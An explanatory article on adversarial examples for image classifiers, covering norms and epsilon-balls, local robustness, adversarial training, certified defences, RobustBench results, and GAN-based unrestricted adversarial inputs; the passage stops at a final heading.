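# Locally robust image classifiers and unrestricted adversarial inputs

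## What is a locally robust classifier, and what is an unrestricted adversarial input?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Since 2013 researchers have known that an attacker can make a classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that people do not notice. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, credits the finding to Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their respective colleagues, who worked on it at about the same time, and recalls coining the name "adversarial examples" for the altered pictures.

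Much work has gone into classifiers that withstand small changes to a picture. Some of these, called locally robust classifiers, come with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size to a given picture will alter the answer. The proof covers only pictures close to known ones. An attacker may instead submit something entirely different, such as a digit drawn from scratch. If people can read the digit but the classifier gets it wrong, the drawing is an unrestricted adversarial input.

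### Images, scores and datasets

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the usual convention, in which a greyscale image of $h$ by $w$ pixels is a list of $hw$ brightness values between 0 and 1, and a colour image has three values per pixel. The classifier turns the list $x$ into one score for each class, and its answer $f(x)$ is the class with the highest score. Most networks rescale the scores so that they are positive and add up to 1, and people then treat them as the classifier's confidence in each label.

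Five public collections of labelled images recur in this research. MNIST holds handwritten digits in greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers per image. SVHN holds colour images of digits at 32 by 32 pixels, cropped from house numbers in Google Street View, and its backgrounds vary far more. JuliaHub's *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset* lists 73,257 images for training, 26,032 for testing and 531,131 extras. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images, also 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 10,000 reserved for testing. MMLab's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* counts 202,599 pictures of the faces of 10,177 celebrities, each picture labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. ImageNet, the hardest of the five, has photographs in 1,000 classes. At 299 by 299 pixels, a common input size, one ImageNet picture is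 a list of 268,203 numbers.

### Norms and the epsilon-ball

To call a change small, one needs a way to measure it. A norm does this by turning the list of pixel differences $v = x' - x$ into a single number. The general formula is

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_i |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

and three versions matter here. The $\ell_0$ norm, a special case, counts how many pixels differ at all. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change. Switching one greyscale pixel from black to white counts as 1 in all three.

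The epsilon-ball around an image $x$ is the set of all images within distance $\epsilon$ of it:

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

The ball around an image is round only in the $\ell_2$ norm. For an image of two pixels, the $\ell_\infty$ ball is a square. A perturbation attack starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly and searches the ball around it for one that the classifier mislabels.

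Goodfellow argues that researchers chose these balls to avoid labelling each new image by hand, and calls it a common misconception that they chose them because small changes are invisible. To count a classifier's mistakes on arbitrary images, somebody has to look at each image and name what it shows, which is slow and expensive. An image close enough to a labelled one can inherit its label. On this view, $\epsilon$ should be as large as it can be without changing what the picture shows, and the set-up is a "toy game" for basic research, with little bearing on what real attackers do.

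### Local robustness at one image

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, call a classifier $\epsilon$-locally-robust at $x$ if, for every image $x'$,

$$\|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \implies f(x) = f(x').$$

Local robustness requires a classifier to give the same answer throughout a ball around an image $x$, whether or not that answer is correct. A program that answered "3" to every picture would satisfy it everywhere. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) therefore distinguishes between consistent predictions, accurate predictions and predictions that are both, and notes that accuracy can be measured only where true labels exist throughout the ball. Nobody has those labels, so the standard approach is to assume that every image in the ball has the same true label as $x$. Under that assumption, a classifier that is correct at $x$ and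 constant over the ball is correct throughout the ball.

No useful classifier can have this property at every image, because wherever the region of 4s meets the region of 9s, some images are so close to the border that a tiny step takes them across. Leino and colleagues point out that if a classifier is locally robust at two images and gives them different labels, the images must lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Otherwise the two balls would share a point that would have to receive both labels. Local robustness therefore holds at particular images, and a "locally robust classifier" is one that is both locally robust and correct at most of the images in a test set.

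### What attacks measure and what proofs establish

The natural summary of local robustness on a test set is the share of images that the classifier gets right throughout their epsilon-balls. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) writes this as a probability over images and their labels, and equates it with accuracy under the strongest possible attack. Checking every image in a ball is infeasible, because with 256 levels of brightness, an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1 around an MNIST digit already holds more than $10^{1100}$ images.

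Researchers approach the number from two sides instead. Write $s_y(x)$ for the score that the classifier gives to class $y$. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified defences, express the question as a minimisation. For the true class $y$ and each wrong class $y'$, find

$$\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \; s_y(x') - s_{y'}(x').$$

An attack searches the ball around $x$ for an image $x'$ that makes this difference negative. If it finds one, the classifier has failed at $x$, but a failed search doesn't rule out that a better attack would succeed. A verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum difference over the ball. If this bound is positive for every wrong class, the ball contains no misclassified image, so no attack within it can succeed.

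Robust accuracy is the share of test images that survive the strongest attack tried. Certified accuracy is the share that come with a proof. The true share lies between them:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true share} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy}.$$

Testing a classifier with attacks can greatly overestimate its robustness. A defence called defensive distillation cut the success rate of the attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of images, so the earlier figure was low because the attacks were weak. Proofs, by contrast, can underestimate robustness. Exact verification is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on all large networks, and the faster methods rely on loose bounds, so they may fail to certify an image that is safe.

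Zico Kolter and Eric Wong trained a classifier so that such proofs would go through. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) reports that its accuracy on MNIST is 98.2% without an attack, and that 94.2% of the test images have certificates in the $\ell_\infty$ norm with $\epsilon = 0.1$. That is a strong result for what it covers, but as *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) stresses, each certificate is a local guarantee and doesn't directly imply anything about the classifier's behaviour elsewhere. Even if the verifier certified an attacker's own drawing, the classifier's answer would be stable around that drawing but could still be wrong.

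### A worked example on one digit

Take a 28 by 28 handwritten digit and the same $\ell_\infty$ ball with $\epsilon = 0.1$. Each of the 784 pixels may become lighter or darker by up to 0.1. If all of them move by the full amount, the image as a whole moves in $\ell_2$ by

$$\sqrt{784 \times 0.1^2} = 28 \times 0.1 = 2.8,$$

and no image in the ball lies further away than that. The result looks like the same digit under a faint grey mottling.

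The digit can also be shifted one pixel to the right with its brightness unchanged. A simplified 1 might be a solid bar 20 pixels high and 3 wide, with ink at 1 and paper at 0. The shift turns the bar's leftmost column from ink to paper and the column just past its right edge from paper to ink, so forty pixels change, each by 1. The shifted digit is at distance 1 from the original in $\ell_\infty$, ten times the permitted radius, and at distance $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$ in $\ell_2$. Real pen strokes have grey edges, so some of the changes would be smaller, though still far above 0.1.

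A reader would not notice a one-pixel shift, and *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022), a paper on comparing images as people do, treats one as imperceptible. Shifting the bar by three pixels puts it at an $\ell_2$ distance of $\sqrt{120} \approx 11.0$ from the original, while a blank image is only $\sqrt{60} \approx 7.7$ away, so erasing the digit counts as a smaller change than moving it slightly. *δ-CLUE* (2021) also used the distance to an empty image for comparison, and concluded from a real MNIST digit that simple norms cannot cope with shifts of even five pixels.

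| Two 28 by 28 images | Pixels that differ ($\ell_0$) | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digit, and a copy with every pixel moved by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| The bar, and the bar one pixel to the right | 40 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| A 4 and a 9, the closest pair in $\ell_2$ | 110 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| A 4 and a 9, the closest pair in $\ell_\infty$ | 121 | 3.82 | 0.76 |

The two pairs of 4s and 9s come from Goodfellow, who looked for the closest MNIST images with different labels, leaving out the 1s because many of them resemble 7s. In $\ell_2$, one 4 is only slightly further from a 9 than from a mottled copy of itself. An $\ell_2$ limit loose enough to allow the shifted bar would let an attacker turn that 4 into a 9. The $\ell_\infty$ norm works better because it stops the attacker from concentrating the whole change in a few pixels to erase or add a stroke. The closest pair in that norm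 is 0.76 apart, so by Leino and colleagues' result, a classifier could be correct and locally robust at both images for any $\epsilon$ below 0.38.

Even so, the shifted digit is far outside the $\ell_\infty$ ball. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that images close in a norm look alike, but images can also look alike without being close. The first claim has exceptions. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) observes that removing a few important edges can change what people see while changing the image only slightly as measured by the norm. A locally robust classifier may well still classify the shifted digit correctly, but its certificate doesn't guarantee this.

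### The oracle and the two definitions

An image outside the ball no longer inherits the label of the image at the center, so its true label has to come from another source, which Song and colleagues call the oracle. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of all digital images. The oracle $o$ assigns one of $K$ labels to each image in a smaller set $\mathcal{O} \subseteq \mathcal{I}$, which excludes random static and other images that don't depict anything. The classifier $f$ assigns a label to every image in $\mathcal{I}$, including static. Let $\mathcal{T} \subset \mathcal{O}$ be a set of test images.

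The perturbation-based adversarial examples are then

$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid \exists x' \in \mathcal{T}: \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \,\wedge\, f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x)\}.$$

In words, $x$ lies within $\epsilon$ of some test image $x'$ that the classifier gets right; $x$ still shows the same thing as $x'$; and the classifier gets $x$ wrong. For unrestricted adversarial examples the definition is much shorter:

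$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \ne f(x)\}.$$

$\mathcal{A}_u$ contains every image $x$ in $\mathcal{O}$ on which the oracle and the classifier disagree, that is, where $o(x) \ne f(x)$. It includes all of $\mathcal{A}_p$, because images in $\mathcal{A}_p$ meet the same condition and must also lie within a fixed distance of a test image.

Under the second definition, an ordinary test error counts as an unrestricted adversarial example. The 1.8% of MNIST images that the Kolter and Wong classifier gets wrong without any attack belong to $\mathcal{A}_u$. Any imperfect classifier therefore has such inputs, and the interesting questions are how easily an attacker can find them and how many there are. Goodfellow prefers to define an adversarial example by intent, as an input that somebody designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it succeeds. This makes it meaningful to measure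 an error rate on adversarial examples, which would always be 100% under the definition of $\mathcal{A}_u$.

In practice, the oracle is a vote among people. Song and colleagues showed each image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and took the majority answer. Workers could also choose "N/A" if a picture looked illegitimate or fitted no class. On ordinary MNIST images, the majority matched the official label 99.6% of the time. Song and colleagues used only digits and faces, the latter classified as female or male, because people find these tasks less ambiguous than CIFAR-10. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest on telling birds from bicycles, with a stricter rule. An attack counts only if every judge agrees on what the image shows and the classifier is confidently wrong. A classifier may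 decline to answer when it is unsure.

Researchers also differ on which images the oracle should accept. For Song and colleagues, $\mathcal{O}$ contains the images that look realistic to people. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, admit any input with a recognisable class. A 5 with a broken stroke on a speckled background, which everyone reads as a 5 but nobody would mistake for a scan of real handwriting, counts only under the second rule. This wider rule seems to suit security better, since an attacker usually needs a misclassification more than a realistic image, but it also requires the defender to classify a wider range of images correctly.

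To check how far such inputs lie from known images, Dunn and colleagues took ten of their generated digits that looked similar to the training images and computed their distances to the whole training set. The nearest training image was 0.838 away in $\ell_\infty$ and 3.28 in $\ell_2$. Perturbation attacks typically use distances of about 0.1 and 1.5, respectively.

### Generative adversarial networks

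An attacker who leaves the ball needs a supply of new images whose labels are known, or nearly so, before anyone votes on them. The first attacks of this kind got them from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. It consists of two neural networks. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. The two train against each other on

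$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

so that $D$ improves at telling real from fake while $G$ improves at passing its fakes off as real. The paper compares them to police and counterfeiters. In theory the game ends when the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data exactly and the discriminator can do no better than answer ½ every time. The word "adversarial" refers to this contest and has no connection with attacks on classifiers.

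A plain GAN gives no control over what the image shows. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, describes the remedy that Mehdi Mirza and Simon Osindero proposed soon afterwards, which was to feed the class label $y$ to both networks so that the generator learns to produce a 7 on request. In *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016) trained the discriminator to predict each image's class as well as whether it was real, and also trained the generator to make the predicted class match the requested one. With such a generator, an attacker can use the requested label in place of the oracle while searching for latent codes whose images the target classifier gets wrong, and people check the labels afterwards.

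The requested label is more reliable for some datasets than for others. When Odena and colleagues generated ImageNet pictures at 128 by 128 pixels, a standard classifier assigned the requested class to only 10.1% of them, whereas it correctly classified 81% of real photographs at that resolution. Digits and faces were much easier to generate, which is probably another reason the first attacks used them.

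## How is a classifier made to resist small perturbations, and how well does it work?

An attacker doesn't need a generator if small pixel changes work, and against an ordinary network they almost always do. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers tested under attack, includes one conventionally trained network for comparison. It classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its accuracy drops to 0.0% if an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8/255 (eight steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale). The best networks trained to resist such changes still classify about 75% of the images correctly.

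### The worst case for a linear classifier

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and answers according to the sign of the result:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b.$$

Suppose the score is positive and correct, and an attacker may move each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker does best by darkening every pixel with a positive weight and brightening every pixel with a negative one, each by the full $\epsilon$. Pixel $i$ then lowers the score by $\epsilon|w_i|$, so

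$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon} s(x+v) = s(x) - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The image is safe if its score, or margin, is larger than $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For example, with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 on three pixels and a constant of −0.5, the image (0.8, 0.3, 0.6) scores 1.1. The absolute weights add up to 3.5. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an attacker can lower the score by at most 0.35, so the answer cannot change. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the attacker can lower it by 1.4, and the altered image (0.4, 0.7, 0.2) scores −0.3, which changes the answer.

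The amount an attacker can move the score grows with the number of pixels. If 784 pixels all have weight 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to $\epsilon = 0.1$ can move the score by 78.4. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. A classifier can therefore be accurate on images with random noise and still fail under attack.

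An invented dataset shows how to make a classifier resist small perturbations, and the drawback of doing so. In images of one class, five pixels are on average 0.3 brighter than a neutral grey and the other 779 are 0.08 brighter. In the other class, they are darker by the same amounts. Each pixel also has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.4 (ignoring the limits at black and white). One classifier gives every pixel weight 1, and another uses only the five pixels that differ most between the classes.

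| Pixels used | Average margin | Most an attacker can remove at $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 63.8 | 78.4 | almost 100% | 10% |
| The five strong ones | 1.5 | 0.5 | 95% | 87% |

A weak pixel adds 0.08 to the average margin but lets an attacker subtract 0.1, so the classifier does better without it under attack. When there is no attack, the weak pixels together are excellent evidence, because their noise averages out over so many pixels. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes this argument using one reliable feature and many weak ones.

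### Adversarial training

In a deep network, how much a pixel matters depends on the rest of the image, so no simple formula gives the worst change. One has to search for it. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the search into training. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L$, which is large when the network has little confidence in the correct label $y$. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst image in each epsilon-ball instead:

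$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

The inner maximisation is a perturbation attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). Training then goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change $\delta$ within the limit to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss.
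3. Move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any pixel that has gone beyond the limit:
$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}\big(\delta + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big).$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then adjust $\theta$ to lower the loss on the resulting images, and go on to the next batch.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255. A pixel that starts 3/255 above its original value and keeps rising reaches 5/255, then 7/255, then stops at 8/255. Each step repeats the linear calculation above, since a network behaves almost linearly over a short enough distance. With ten steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

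The method depends on the inner search finding a perturbed image whose loss is close to the highest possible within the allowed perturbations. Madry and colleagues restarted the search from many random points and found that it ended at similar losses. This suggests, but does not prove, that other gradient searches would not do much better.

Adversarially trained networks rely less on fine detail. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compared which spatial frequencies PGD attacks exploit in different CIFAR-10 classifiers. High frequencies are patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next, and low frequencies are broad areas of light and dark. The adversarially trained network was less sensitive to high frequencies than the ordinary one. Its internal representations of different images were also less varied, much as the robust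 classifier in the invented dataset discarded most of its evidence.

A common variant called TRADES, by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, makes the compromise adjustable. Its loss adds the ordinary error to $\beta$ times the disagreement between the network's outputs on the clean and the attacked image. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied $\beta$ from 2 to 6 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. As $\beta$ rose, ordinary accuracy fell steadily from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with $\beta = 3$ and then declined slightly.

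### Certified defences

Unlike adversarial training, a certified defence can prove that a classifier resists every perturbation in the ball. It does this by computing a lower bound on the score difference over the whole ball. For a linear classifier, the formula above gives an exact bound. Methods for deep networks extend this formula in different ways.

*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) stays closest to the linear case. For a network with one hidden layer, it computes an upper bound $K$, valid at every image, on the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the score difference's gradient. No change within $\epsilon$ can then lower the difference by more than $\epsilon K$, so an image is safe if its margin is larger than $\epsilon K$. $K$ depends only on the network's weights, so one calculation serves for all images, but $K$ must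 be large enough to cover the point where this sum is largest. On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the method guaranteed that no attack could push the error above 35%, a certified accuracy of 65%.

Interval bounds are simpler and work for deeper networks. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, start with the range of values that each pixel can take in the ball and work out the range of every unit, layer by layer. A layer with weight matrix $W$ and constants $b$ turns midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$ into

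$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute weights. The method ignores the fact that units depend on the same pixels. If two units both copy a pixel that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but the intervals allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors pile up over the layers. Training on the bounds themselves keeps them small, because the network learns weights for which the intervals stay narrow.

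Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's convex relaxation keeps track of more of these dependencies. It is the method behind the MNIST classifier with certificates for 94.2% of the test images at $\epsilon = 0.1$. The networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. For a unit whose input $z$ may lie anywhere between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, Wong and Kolter allow every output $a$ in a triangle:

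$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

With $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, an input of 0 gives an output of 0 in the real network, but the triangle permits any output from 0 to 0.75. The relaxed network can produce every output the real one can, along with others, so if the relaxed network cannot be pushed to a wrong answer, neither can the real one. All the constraints are now linear, so the search for the worst case is a linear program. A quick approximate solution to the dual of that program still gives a valid bound, so the method is fast enough to use during training.

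These three methods give $\ell_\infty$ certificates that hold with certainty for the given network and image. They do much worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The one RobustBench entry with a listed proof, a small network from 2020 that combines intervals with a linear relaxation, has a certified accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point, but its accuracy on unperturbed images is only 44.73%. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) raised the certified accuracy to about 35%.

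Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, does not analyse the network's layers at all. It builds a new classifier that adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image many times, asks the original network about each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no change with an $\ell_2$ norm below

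$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the new classifier's answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With only two classes, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. At $p_A = 0.99$ it is 1.16.

The formula also comes from the linear case. Among all networks that give the winning answer on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, a linear one is the easiest to attack. $R$ is how far an image must move before a linear network loses its majority, so any other network with the same $p_A$ keeps its majority at least that far.

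The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it. Since nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, Cohen and colleagues estimated it by running the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a given certificate is wrong.

Smoothing scales to ImageNet, and diffusion models have improved it greatly. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from images, and can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) used one to clean each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier, and certified 71% of ImageNet test images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model as the classifier and certified over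 70% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius.

These figures are far better than 35%, but they are not directly comparable because the balls are very different. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by $0.5/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.009$, or 2.3/255, moves the image an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5. A certificate with $\ell_2$ radius 0.5 thus covers all $\ell_\infty$ changes only up to 2.3/255. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the equivalent limit is about 0.33/255, less than one step of brightness. Huang and colleagues also note that certified defences often slow a classifier down considerably or do worse under actual attack than adversarial training.

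### Why early results were too high

Most defences have no proof of robustness, so their reported robustness depends on the attack used to test them. PGD follows the gradient, so a defence can defeat it by making the gradient useless. If a classifier rounds its input to a few brightness levels, tiny changes usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. A slightly larger change within the permitted limit may still change the answer. Random noise inside the classifier can also defeat PGD by making the gradient unreliable.

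Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up the *RobustBench* leaderboard to make results comparable. They exclude classifiers that have generally zero gradients, use randomness when classifying, or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard attack tests these reliably. The leaderboard therefore ranks only defences that are relatively easy to test.

The standard test is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed. It runs four attacks in order, each on the images that survived the ones before:

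- PGD with automatically chosen step sizes, using the usual loss;
- the same search with a loss that stays the same when a network multiplies all its scores by a constant, since very large scores can otherwise make the gradient vanish;
- an attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label;
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients and tries out random changes to square patches.

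AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robustly classified only if all of them fail. It needs no tuning for each defence, so poor tuning can't make it look weak. For almost all the classifiers that Croce and colleagues tested, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper introducing the classifier had reported. Four published CIFAR-10 defences on the leaderboard have ordinary accuracies of 89% to 94% but robust accuracies between 0% and 1.4%.

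AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy found by any other attack, including adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. MeanSparse, a recent defence, adds a step to an already robust network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. It raised the AutoAttack score of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack reduced the score to 73.10%, lower than without MeanSparse. The same happened with another CIFAR-10 network, and RobustBench lists a third case on CIFAR-100, where the score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the original network. In all three cases, the apparent gain came from making AutoAttack less effective.

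### Current results and the role of generated images

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional network on RobustBench | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Huang and colleagues | 95.13% | 72.03% |
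| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still first on the leaderboard. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer, a type of network that compares patches of an image with one another, scored higher but is not on the leaderboard. Robustness depends strongly on the perturbation limit. Huang and colleagues' network gets 91.74% of images right at 2/255, close to its ordinary accuracy, and about 20 percentage points less at 8/255.

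On ImageNet the usual limit is 4/255. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024) trained a billion-parameter network on about a billion web images and reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with one-step attacks, then finished with a short period on full-size images with three-step attacks. The highest ImageNet figure in a 2026 comparison of RobustBench entries is 62.12%, but it may be too high because the network uses MeanSparse.

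Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 comes from generated training images. Adversarially trained networks overfit badly, and their robustness on test images eventually gets worse even as the training loss keeps falling. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and diffusion models can supply millions more. Wu and colleagues trained the same type of transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images and tested it with 40 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with real images only, 73.77% with 90% generated images, and 73.56% with generated images alone. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 77% to 94%. The effect is this large partly because transformers need more data than older designs, but Bartoldson and colleagues also reached 71.7% under AutoAttack with a conventional design and no real images in its training set.

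The diffusion models in this work learned from the same CIFAR-10 training set, so the classifiers improve without new photographs. It is uncertain why the generated images help so much. Bartoldson and colleagues found that more realistic generated images led to more robust classifiers. Huang and colleagues suspect that realism may not be the most important factor, and point to evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. The attacks during training are still small pixel changes, and the generated images only provide more starting points for them.

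Huang and colleagues also used the internal representations a diffusion model computes while removing noise. They trained a classifier to make its representation of an attacked image resemble the diffusion model's representation of the original. On ImageNet at 4/255, one network's robust accuracy rose from 49.40% with ordinary adversarial training to 54.34% with generated images and 56.42% with the diffusion features as well. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion features added between 0.55 and 1.27 points when the training set already contained at least 20 million generated images. Replacing the diffusion features with features from a classifier trained on noisy images made a CIFAR-10 network slightly less robust than using neither, so exposure to noise alone doesn't explain the benefit.

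*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) trained small classifiers on top of an unaltered diffusion model and reported up to 56% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The same classifier scored 44% under one of AutoAttack's component attacks used alone. A classifier without randomness cannot score lower against one component than against the full AutoAttack on the same images, but this method adds random noise to its input. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with an attack that averages over the randomness, and the robust accuracy dropped substantially. With the noise held fixed, the features resisted small changes better than an ordinary network did, but not well enough to replace adversarial training.

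### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the ordinary accuracy of 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench with that of conventional ones. The robust classifiers were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than conventional networks of the same or a similar design on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet at 4/255. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 counting only exact matches in design.

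The gap is larger against the best conventional classifiers, at 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet, partly because they differ in size and training data. The gap has narrowed over the years, with the average CIFAR-10 entry's ordinary accuracy rising from 87.1% in 2018 to 91.4% in 2024. Wu and colleagues' classifier reaches 95.76%, which is higher than the conventional network on RobustBench, but it uses a larger network and 50 million extra images. The best conventional classifiers reach 99.5%.

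### How people do on the same images

Human accuracy on attacked images helps show how much a classifier could improve on 75%, the best result so far. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network at 8/255, and showed the attacked versions to three people. On average, the three labelled about 64% correctly, and did clearly better on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

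Some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues added GPT-4 as a fourth judge and counted an image as valid if at least two judges named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect changed what the image showed. Excluding all 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

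The three people were members of the research team, and the attack was aimed at the network, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how well people would withstand an attack designed to fool them. It is better evidence about the test, which relies on the usual assumption that every image in the ball keeps the original's label. By this count, that assumption fails at 8/255 for at least 7% of CIFAR-10 test images. A classifier certified to give the same answer throughout one of those balls would be wrong somewhere inside it.

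Bartoldson and colleagues also trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the results. In the extrapolation, robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, about the same as their estimate of human accuracy. They estimated that reaching that level with current methods, even with unlimited training images, would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

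## How does searching a GAN's latent codes find images that fool a robust classifier?

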